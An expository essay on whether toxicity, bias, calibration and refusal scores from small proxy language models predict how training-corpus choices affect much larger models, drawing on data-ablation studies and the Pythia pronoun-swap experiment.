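# Whether safety scores from small language models predict what training data does to large ones

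## What a data ablation is and what a safety score would have to predict

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. The contents of the corpus shape what the model later writes, so developers have to choose what to include before they train it. They can keep or drop forum posts, filter web pages lightly or heavily, and add more or less computer code. Each choice produces a different corpus, and training a large model on every candidate would cost far too much.

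So they train small models instead. A data ablation is an experiment that trains otherwise identical models on different corpora to see what effect the difference in data has. The small models are proxy models, and the target model is the larger model whose behaviour they should predict. The corpus effect is the difference in a score between two models that differ only in their training data.

Developers use the method mainly to find the corpus that makes the most capable model. There is much less evidence on whether it also works for safety. A developer might find that one corpus makes a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) more toxic than another corpus does. The developer would then want to know whether the same would be true of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

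### How the experiment runs

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, in which a developer trains one small model per candidate corpus, all the same size, scores them on the same tests, and assumes that the corpus with the best score will also be best at the target size. A variant that uses more compute trains models of several small sizes on each corpus, fits a curve to their scores, and extends it to the target size. Either way, the developer then trains one large model on the winning corpus and usually never learns how the other corpora would have done.

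Two models count as "otherwise identical" only if the developer holds constant the number of parameters, the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. Even then, scores vary with the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the training documents. Magnusson and colleagues trained every 1B model with three seeds, and for some corpora the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy on most of their question-answering tests. This variation is called the noise floor, and developers can't detect a corpus effect smaller than it.

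One reason to expect small models to be informative is that their loss, the size of their errors in predicting text, tends to track that of larger models trained on the same data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) open *Small-to-Large Generalization* with a question a safety team might ask, whether removing a data source increases toxicity, but they measured loss. They trained models of 40M to 760M parameters on ten different corpora and compared the losses on six test sets. A corpus that gave a low loss at 57M generally gave a low loss at 760M too, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. At 40M, with 370 times less, the agreement stayed high on four test sets and weakened on two sets of factual and reading questions. Even on two tasks where the small models did no better than guessing, their losses tracked those of the large model.

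That last result is encouraging for using weak models to predict how training data affects stronger ones, but it applies to loss. Loss is a smooth average over many predictions, and training directly reduces it. Toxicity scores and refusal rates don't have either property, so whether the result extends to them would have to be tested separately.

Training on a corpus produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most of the other methods in AI development as ways of harnessing what this prediction training has already produced. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences between answers, and other reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.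 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, and that models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things, in the reinforcement-learning stage. A data ablation often stops at the base model because that costs less. The public mostly uses models that have been through post-training, so a safety score from a small base model would have to predict the behavior of a model that is both larger and post-trained.

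### Four kinds of safety score

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how rude, hateful or threatening a generated text is. A widely known procedure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare online, it drew equally from four ranges of toxicity. The first half of each sentence served as a prompt. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the text is toxic.

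Two figures summarize these scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. For the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 0.51 and toxicity probability was 0.48.

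If every prompt carried the same risk, about one toxic continuation in forty would produce the 0.48, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of generations. With no prompt, GPT-2 reached 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of generations.

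The classifier makes systematic mistakes. When three of the researchers rated 100 GPT-2 passages by hand, they agreed with Perspective API 80% of the time, compared with 88% for web documents. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English. In a data ablation, a corpus with more writing by or about minorities could therefore raise the toxicity score without making the model any more abusive.

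In the same work, Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic web documents and, in a separate run, on toxic ones. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.23 after the non-toxic training and 0.77 after the toxic training. Data can clearly move this score in a small model. But the 54-point gap is far larger than any a developer will see between two plausible corpora, and the comparison covers only one model size.

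**Bias.** Many bias tests use only the probabilities that a model assigns to prewritten sentences, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. In a sentence-pair test, the two sentences differ by a word or two, as in "He was too emotional to run the company" and "She was too emotional to run the company". The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

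Pronoun tests measure gender stereotypes about occupations. In the sentence "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the mechanic, which goes against the stereotype. Changing "she" to "he" would make the sentence fit the stereotype. The tester measures how often the model connects the pronoun with the right person in each type of sentence. A model that is right in 80% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and 65% of those that go against it has a gap of 15 percentage points. A simpler test compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" after an occupation.

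A small model can score 50% on a sentence-pair test because it has learned too little about the words to prefer either version. So a proxy model that looks unbiased may just be weak, and two corpora that produce equal scores at that size may produce different scores in larger models.

**Calibration.** This is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be a number that the model states in words or the probability that it computes for its chosen answer. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

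ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all the bins. An invented case with 100 answers and three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

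The error is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15. The model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling. Across all 100 answers, its average confidence is 0.66 and its accuracy is 0.55, a difference of only 0.11.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If it guesses on four-option questions, always reports 25% confidence and is right a quarter of the time, its calibration error is zero. Proxy models often score near chance on hard questions, so their calibration scores have to be read alongside their accuracy.

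To measure **refusal**, the tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, such as how to make a weapon or defraud a pensioner, and a judge marks each reply as a refusal or compliance. The judge can be a person, another language model or a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.

The refusal score depends heavily on how the judge treats an incompetent answer. A 1B model may accept a request for bomb-making instructions and then write nonsense, which one judge will count as compliance and another as harmless. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so careful testers add innocent requests that merely sound dangerous. Of the four scores, refusal has the weakest link to the training corpus. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so a low refusal rate from it is hard to interpret.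 A developer who wants to compare two corpora on refusal has to put both small models through the same post-training first.

### Level, corpus effect and ranking

Suppose a developer trains one small model on corpus A and another on corpus B, and finds that 12% of the first model's outputs are toxic, compared with 15% of the second's. Here are two hypothetical outcomes for the large model.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus effect (B minus A) |
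|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Large model, first outcome | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Large model, second outcome | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

In the first outcome, the level of toxicity rises with model size on both corpora and the corpus effect grows from 3 to 10 points, but A still ranks as the cleaner corpus. In the second outcome, the level also rises but the ranking reverses, so a developer who trusted the small models would have picked the worse corpus.

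These are separate facts, and an experiment can establish one without establishing the others. A developer can't use the level to choose between corpora. If the large model had given 22% and 25%, toxicity would have risen by 10 points for both corpora and A would still lead by 3. The level does matter for other decisions, such as whether to release the model or how much post-training it needs. But someone who trains a family of models on one corpus and plots toxicity against size has measured only the level.

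To choose between corpora, a developer needs to know both the ranking and the corpus effect. The ranking would be enough if toxicity were the only concern. But training on B may produce a model that programs better, and a developer who would accept 3 extra points of toxicity for that might well not accept 10. The corpus effect can also disappear in the large model, and a developer who rejected B would then have given up a useful corpus for no benefit.

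Whether an effect grows also depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the large model gave 24% and 30%, the difference between the corpora would double to 6 points, but the ratio would stay the same. The corpus effect as defined above is the difference in points, which is what a user of the finished model would notice.

Random variation between training runs can also change which corpus scores better. Suppose the 3-point gap between the small models is real, and that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top of the range that Magnusson and colleagues report for accuracy (toxicity scores may well behave differently). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the small models will rank A and B in the wrong order about one time in seven. Averaging three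 seeds per corpus reduces this to about one in thirty. An apparent reversal between sizes may therefore be real or may be due to chance at either size, and we can't tell which without repeated seeds. Two statistics address this problem for whole sets of corpora. Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs that the proxy models rank in the right order, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores between models divided by the random variation of one model's score.

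### The size of the extrapolation

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Running the model on each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The largest configuration in *DataDecide*, a model of 1B parameters trained on 100B tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

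Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI systems, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 830,000 times as much. The figure is uncertain because it rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. If it is off by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio is still between roughly 400,000 and 1.7 million.

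I found no comparably reliable estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's table of models above 10²⁵ operations includes none of them. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers the computation from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The gap in computation has probably widened since Grok 4. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that pace would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 4 million times the computation used for the 1B model.

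A developer with money can use larger proxies. Training an 8B model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, which cuts the gap to Grok 4 to a factor of 13,000. That is still far larger than the 370-fold gap that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, and they tested losses rather than safety scores. Magnusson and colleagues made some predictions across a 10,000-fold gap, but their target was a 1B model, the size used as the proxy when the target is a frontier model.

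## Ranking corpora with small models: DataDecide and the signal-to-noise ratio

Checking a small-model ranking requires training the large model on every corpus, including those a developer would have rejected based on the small models' results. Magnusson and colleagues did this for *DataDecide*, with 1B parameters as the target size. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. The 1B models ran to completion with all three seeds, but at the smaller sizes the second and third runs stopped early, because a developer trying to save compute wouldn't do full reruns.

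The corpora reflect the choices that developers face. Some are public collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Some are variants of a single collection, such as Dolma 1.7 without its code or without its Reddit posts. The rest come from applying stricter or looser quality filters, or from mixing two collections in different proportions. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training a 150M model took about 2% of the computation needed for a 1B model.

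The researchers then scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. None of the ten is a safety score.

### How often the small models were right

Decision accuracy compares the two rankings one pair of corpora at a time:

Decision accuracy = (1 / P) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

Here ŷ is the score that the small models predict for a corpus, y is the large model's score averaged over three seeds, and P is the number of pairs. The bracket counts 1 when both sizes favor the same corpus and 0 when they disagree. Here is an invented case with three corpora:

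| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 58% |
| B | 43% | 56% |
| C | 46% | 64% |

Corpus C ranks first at both model sizes, but B ranks above A at the small size and below it at the large size. The two sizes agree on two of the three pairs, so decision accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, and the developer still picks the best corpus. If the sizes had instead disagreed only on B and C, decision accuracy would also have been 67%, but the developer would have picked the wrong corpus.

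Decision accuracy also ignores how much the corpora differ. In the example, C's lead over B grows from 3 points to 8, but the pair counts as one correct call regardless of the gap's size. A wrong call between two nearly equal corpora does the developer almost no harm, but it lowers decision accuracy as much as choosing a much worse corpus.

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. In about 80% of these pairs, the corpus that gave 150M models the higher average accuracy also did so for 1B models, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each tenfold increase in the computation used by the small models raised agreement by about the same amount.

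Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a method that trains models of several small sizes on each corpus and extrapolates their scores to 1B. None led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of computation. The standard version predicted the 1B scores with an average error of about 3 percentage points, which is respectable for forecasting a score but can easily exceed the difference between two rival corpora.

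Ranking corpora at one model size can't predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. The 80% figure suggests that this happened fairly rarely between 150M and 1B. But the researchers often saw the curves cross, and they say real crossings are hard to tell from random variation.

### Easy tests, hard tests and likelihoods

The 80% is an average over ten tests that behaved very differently. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less computation than the target. MMLU, which draws on exams in many subjects, also took little computation to predict. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, needed far more computation before the small models' rankings were useful. SocialIQA, on everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. BoolQ, made up of yes-or-no questions about a passage,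 was the worst, because the only models that ranked the corpora better than chance were partly trained copies of the 1B models.

Part of the trouble is that accuracy discards information. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 after training on one corpus and 0.20 after training on another, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 0.30. Accuracy is zero both times, although the model has clearly learned something from the second corpus. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the corpora by the average probability of the correct answer and used that ranking to predict accuracy at 1B.

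Scoring the small models by likelihood worked at least as well as accuracy at most of the small sizes, and it worked better on five of the ten tests. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, decision accuracy passed 80% with 0.01% of the target model's computation, about what it takes to train a 10M model. The improvement was large on the programming tests because small models can hardly write a working program, so their accuracy had carried almost no information. Decision accuracy stayed near chance on two mathematics tests. These became predictable only when the researchers also scored the 1B models by likelihood, which changes what is being predicted.

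The total probability of all the answers, wrong ones included, predicted the 1B ranking about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much the corpus has exposed the model to the subject. If so, a likelihood score from a very small model partly measures what the corpus is about. Accuracy also tended to overtake likelihood as a predictor once the proxy used more than about a tenth of the target's computation.

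### Measuring signal and noise

Two properties help explain why some tests transfer. Scores on a good test differ widely between corpora, and they change little when nothing about the data has changed. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio that a developer can calculate before training any large model:

Signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

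Noise = standard deviation of one model's last n checkpoints / their average

Signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The averages in the signal and the noise roughly cancel, so the ratio is close to the gap between the best and worst corpora divided by the random variation. Two of the tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, had nearly the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but the noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. The ratios are therefore about 13.5 and 5.6, and the decision accuracy of CommonsenseQA depended more on which late checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) the researchers used.

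Heineman and colleagues measured noise between the late checkpoints of a single run because repeating runs with different seeds takes a lot of compute. To check whether checkpoints could replace repeated runs, they trained 20 extra 1B models on a single corpus. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training documents. Tests that varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

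The correlation is good evidence of which tests are noisy but weaker evidence of how noisy they are, because the two standard deviations can be correlated without being equal. To tell whether a 3-point corpus effect is real, a developer still needs to know how many points scores vary between runs.

The researchers compared the ratio with decision accuracy on the *DataDecide* models, using models of 60M to 750M parameters to predict results at 1B. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio correlated with it at R = 0.791, accounting for about 63% of the variation between tests. They had tried more than 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that correlated best, which would normally be a reason to discount the result. But an ordinary standard deviation across corpora did almost as well, so the choice of definition probably didn't matter much.

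The remaining 37% is still a lot for a developer who relies on one test. At 1B, the signal-to-noise ratios for SocialIQA, the programming test HumanEval and ARC Challenge were close, at 5.5, 6.1 and 6.6 respectively. But ranking the corpora by the ordinary scores of 150M models gave decision accuracies of 55%, 74% and 83% on those tests.

A test can also become less useful as models grow. Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio for larger models, using groups of open models with similar training budgets because nobody had trained models on 25 corpora at those sizes. The ratio for SocialIQA fell from 8.7 at 1.5B parameters to 2.0 at 32B. For a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5B to 4.5 at 7B.

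### What made the predictions better

The largest gains came from replacing each test's usual score with bits per byte, a continuous measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. These are the results when 150M models predicted the ranking at 1B:

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
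|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| 30 tests combined | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same score to the small and the large models, so the last column concerns which corpus gives the 1B model better bits per byte, not which one helps it solve more problems. The mathematics result in *DataDecide* shows that the two can differ widely, since small models' likelihoods barely predicted how many problems the 1B models solved.

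Averaging several late checkpoints helped a little, raising decision accuracy on the combined score from 68.9% to 71.3% with 60M models as proxies. It also takes little extra compute, because the checkpoints already exist.

The third method was to drop noisy parts of a test. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects within MMLU by their signal-to-noise ratio and found that the 16 with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, using only the six topics with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Some of the noise came from mistakes in the questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

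Having more questions did not guarantee less noise or better rankings. AutoBencher had about 30,000 questions and was still the noisiest of the six tests in that comparison, while 1,000 questions from ARC Easy ranked the corpora better than all of MMLU.

The 30 tests in *Signal and Noise* cover knowledge, mathematics and programming. As with *DataDecide*, there is no safety score among them.

### Whether the ranking survives a change of settings

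Khaddaj and colleagues give the most optimistic account of transfer. Agreement between their small and large models broke down only when the large model used 370 times as much computation as the small one, and then on just two test sets. The large model had only 19 times as many parameters, but it also trained on more tokens.

Their design made agreement easier to find than it would be for most developers. Six of their ten corpora each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and such different corpora should produce large effects at any model size. The correlation across ten corpora can also be high even if two corpora next to each other in the ranking swap places, and developers usually have to choose between corpora that rank close together.

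In the same work, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies of 125M to 760M parameters to choose training documents for a 760M model. Every proxy beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's computation fell to about a quarter of the target's. Decisions based on a proxy can therefore get worse after a 4-fold gap, even though losses can agree across a 175-fold gap.

A small model's ranking of corpora can also depend on the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125M model, using three seeds, on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave lower loss and higher accuracy on five tests at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures when the rate was slightly higher.

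They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on held-out text is

Change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × b

The quantity a is large when a step that lowers the loss on the training corpus also lowers it on the held-out text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves upward along that step. In an invented example, corpus A has a = 1.0 and b = 20, and corpus B has a = 0.8 and b = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0090 on A and 0.0078 on B. At 0.05, it falls by 0.025 on A and 0.034 on B. The ranking reverses because the curvature term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at the higher rate A's larger b outweighs its larger a.

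Developers tune a large model's learning rate to suit the corpus they have chosen. A data ablation with one fixed learning rate may therefore rank a corpus highly only because it happens to suit that rate. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of *DataDecide*. Its 80% figure measures agreement between small and large models trained at preset learning rates, and tuned large models might rank the corpora differently.

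They propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. At such low rates, the first term of the formula dominates, and the order in which it ranks corpora seems to change little with model size. They also prove a version of this for random feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, it will very probably rank two corpora in the same order as an infinitely wide network would.

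The researchers tested 23 corpora, using target models of up to 1B parameters that they tuned separately for each corpus. With proxies trained at usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and tuned targets was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. At the low rates it rose above 0.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, those correlations mean that the proxies put roughly 78% and 88% of pairs of corpora in the right order. The 78% is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, so the two groups disagree less about how well ordinary proxies work than about whether that is good enough. A developer who used a proxy trained at a usual learning rate and considered only its top few corpora could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best corpus would have given.

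### Filtered and unfiltered text change places

Better settings don't help if a different corpus is better for the large model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found such a reversal between filtered and unfiltered web pages. They took random samples of 670M to 10B tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and trained models of 15M to 7B parameters. Their main measure was loss on three sets of cleaner text, so the result concerns capability.

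The comparison on the smallest sample covered the raw text and five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. The 15M model did better on four of the filtered versions than on the raw text, and this ranking showed no sign of changing. Models with 330M or more parameters did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, provided they were trained long enough.

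The result depends on each model going through its corpus many times. A strict filter leaves little text, so a large model soon learns all it can from it, while the raw sample still contains useful material mixed with low-quality text. The crossover therefore depends on how much raw text there is. With a 1B model, raw text beat RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, after about one pass through the 670M-token sample but only after about ten passes through the 10B-token sample. Ten passes is 100B tokens, as many as each 1B model in *DataDecide* trained on. With more raw text, filtering could still work better for the same model and amount of computation.

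For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The projection is shaky because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10B tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. If it is roughly right, small-model capability results that favor filtering still hold for today's largest runs on English web text. A developer with much less raw text, as in a less widely used language, could reach the crossover with far less compute.

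Mohri and colleagues also shuffled the words in extra web documents and added them to the original sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. The 15M model always did worse with the shuffled text. At 330M, every mixture except the largest eventually beat the original sample. They suggest that a large model has enough capacity to store the patterns of bad text separately from those of good text, while a small model has to compromise between them.

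They illustrate this with a simple linear model of rank r, meaning that it can represent r independent patterns. The lowest error it can reach is

Σ_{j>r} σ_j² + unavoidable noise

where σ_j is the strength of pattern j, from strongest to weakest. With strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model of rank 1 is left with an error of 4 + 1 = 5 above the noise, a model of rank 2 with 1, and a model of rank 3 with none. Once there is room for every pattern, the junk no longer displaces anything useful.

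This explanation is less comforting for safety, because the large version of the linear model has learned the bad patterns as well as the good ones. If the same holds for toxic web pages, a large model could predict clean text well and still continue a toxic prompt fluently. The experiments measured only how well the models predict clean text.

### Carrying the results over to safety scores

Of the tests in *DataDecide*, WinoGrande and SocialIQA are closest in form to safety tests. In WinoGrande, the model works out which of two nouns fits a sentence, much as in a pronoun test of gender bias. Both were among the harder tests to predict, which is a reason for caution, but they measure common sense, so this is hardly evidence about bias scores. The capability results suggest three questions about each safety score: how widely it would separate corpora, how much it would vary by chance, and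 whether a continuous version exists.

Calibration is the easiest case to test because the models in *DataDecide* already assign a probability to every answer on ten tests, and a researcher could calculate their calibration error from those outputs. The accuracy results don't show whether a ranking of corpora by calibration would hold from small models to large ones, because two corpora can produce equally accurate models with very different confidence.

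The usual stereotype score has the same weakness as accuracy because it counts which sentence the model prefers but not by how much. Averaging the difference in log probability between the two sentences would keep that information and might raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Random seeds would still matter, since repeated training of the Pythia models shows that bias scores vary between otherwise identical runs.

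For toxicity, the obvious continuous substitute is the probability that a model assigns to toxic text, which even a very small model provides. The results on loss suggest that this probability would transfer fairly well, but it would mostly reflect how much toxic text the corpus contains, which a developer can find out by running a classifier over the corpus. The developer needs to know how often the model writes something toxic after an ordinary prompt. Ranking corpora by that rate may give a different order, as the failure of likelihoods to predict mathematics scores suggests. The low learning rates that Wang and colleagues recommend are likewise suited to comparing losses, but they leave a model so undertrained that measuring the toxicity of its generated text would reveal very little.

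Dropping noisy parts of a test is also riskier for safety tests than for MMLU, where a subject can be removed without much harm. A rare category of dangerous request may be noisy because it is rare, and removing it would improve the signal-to-noise ratio while hiding the behavior that the developer most wants to catch. There is even less evidence about refusal, since all five studies used base language models and none post-trained them.

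Another limitation is the size of the target model. Going from 150M to 1B in *DataDecide* multiplies the computation by about 50, while going from 1B to Grok 4 multiplies it by more than 700,000. These studies provide little evidence above 1B. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13B model, but they used smaller models trained on one corpus, so their results can't show whether small models predict how different corpora would rank. Mohri and colleagues compared raw and filtered text in models of up to 7B parameters and found that the ranking could reverse.

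Some of this could be fixed without training anything, because Magnusson and colleagues released all their models. Anyone could run a toxicity or bias test on the 75 finished 1B models and on the 150M models, then compute the decision accuracy for that score across 300 pairs of corpora. One of those pairs is Dolma 1.7 with and without Reddit, a choice that a developer might make for safety reasons. The result would apply only to 1B base models, but it would show whether toxicity rankings hold even across the 50-fold gap in compute where capability rankings mostly do.

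The filtering result means that a developer could miss a trade-off between capability and toxicity even if small models ranked corpora perfectly on toxicity. Suppose a filtered corpus beats raw text on both measures in small models, so the developer uses the filter. If raw text becomes better for capability at a larger size while the filtered text remains less toxic, the developer has to choose between the two, which the small-model ablation gave no reason to expect.

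## Gender bias in the Pythia models: a change to the data and ten random seeds

To learn whether small models predict the effect of data on bias, a researcher has to make the same change to the training data of models of several sizes and measure the bias of each. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this for gender bias. They released a family of open language models with 70M to 12B parameters, all trained on the same documents in the same order. Each model trained on about 300B tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text.

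These models are small by 2026 standards. The largest one in the bias experiment has 6.9B parameters and took about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb. Grok 4 took an estimated 40,000 times as many.

### Replacing "he" with "she"

The researchers started from a copy of each model saved 21B tokens before the end of training. They reran the remaining 7% of training on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for the models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version that replaced the pronouns in the last 63B tokens, or 21% of training.

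Each retrained model has a counterpart that finished training on the ordinary text. The two share the same starting weights, the first 79% or 93% of training and the same document order, so the changed pronouns account for nearly all of the difference in their scores. Biderman and colleagues point out that two separate corpora would have differed in many other ways. They also cite evidence that data order alone can affect bias.

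This control makes the experiment less like a real choice of corpus, because no developer would train on text that always calls John "she". A developer who drops a forum or tightens a filter changes the topics, style and quality of the text together, and probably changes the balance of pronouns only slightly.

### Two tests adapted for text generators

The researchers measured bias with WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. Neither test was meant for models that generate text, so they had to adapt both.

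WinoBias is a pronoun test about occupations in which some sentences fit a stereotype and others go against it. Biderman and colleagues kept only the sentences that fit and turned each into a question with two possible answers. In one sentence, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the question is whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The stereotyped answer is "her". The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability, so 1 means the model always follows the stereotype and 0.5 means it has no overall preference.

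This version of the test can fail to separate stereotypes about occupations from a general preference for one gender's pronouns. If "her" is the stereotyped answer to half of the questions, a model that always answers "her" will score 0.5, the same as a model with no stereotypes about occupations. Training on text full of "she" and "her" is likely to make a model favor feminine pronouns for all occupations, and that alone could bring a high score down towards 0.5.

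Language models do have a general preference of this kind, usually for masculine pronouns. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested 28 models, including Pythia models, on sentences without words that tend to appear near one gender. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither the masculine nor the feminine version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For example, 22 of the 28 models gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "she". The models also consistently gave higher probabilities to the masculine versions of WinoBias sentences.

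CrowS-Pairs tests language models for bias using pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is about a group that has historically faced disadvantage in the United States, and the other is about a contrasting group. The original has 1,508 pairs covering nine types of bias, including gender, race, religion and age, according to nyu-mll, the New York University group that distributes it. Its designers built the test for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. Biderman and colleagues instead compared the perplexity of the two sentences, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text, and treated the sentence with the lower perplexity as the model's preference. They used only the English pairs about gender.

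### The effect at four sizes

Bias fell at every size on both tests. On CrowS-Pairs the drop was clearest in the larger models, which had also started out more biased. On WinoBias the effect also grew with size, and the 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. The models lost little general ability as measured by LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

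Changing the corpus therefore moved the scores in the same direction at 70M as at 6.9B, a model about 100 times larger. A developer who compared the two versions of the text at 70M would have picked the right one for 6.9B, at least on these scores, but would have underestimated the size of the difference.

Whether the ranking held on WinoBias depends on what counts as less biased, because a model that picks the anti-stereotypical pronoun more often is also biased. Suppose the ordinary 6.9B model had scored 0.55 and the retrained one 0.42 (invented figures). The stereotype score would fall by 13 points, but the distance from 0.5 would rise from 5 points to 8. A developer who wanted a neutral model would then choose the ordinary training text at 6.9B, even if the retrained models were closer to neutral at every smaller size.

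The change of sign also suggests that the 6.9B model learned more than a general preference for "her". As that preference grows, a model should first switch to "her" for the occupations it most associates with women, so its score on a balanced test should approach 0.5 without going much below it. A score clearly below 0.5 means either that the test has more questions with a masculine stereotype than a feminine one or that the model has partly reversed its associations with occupations.

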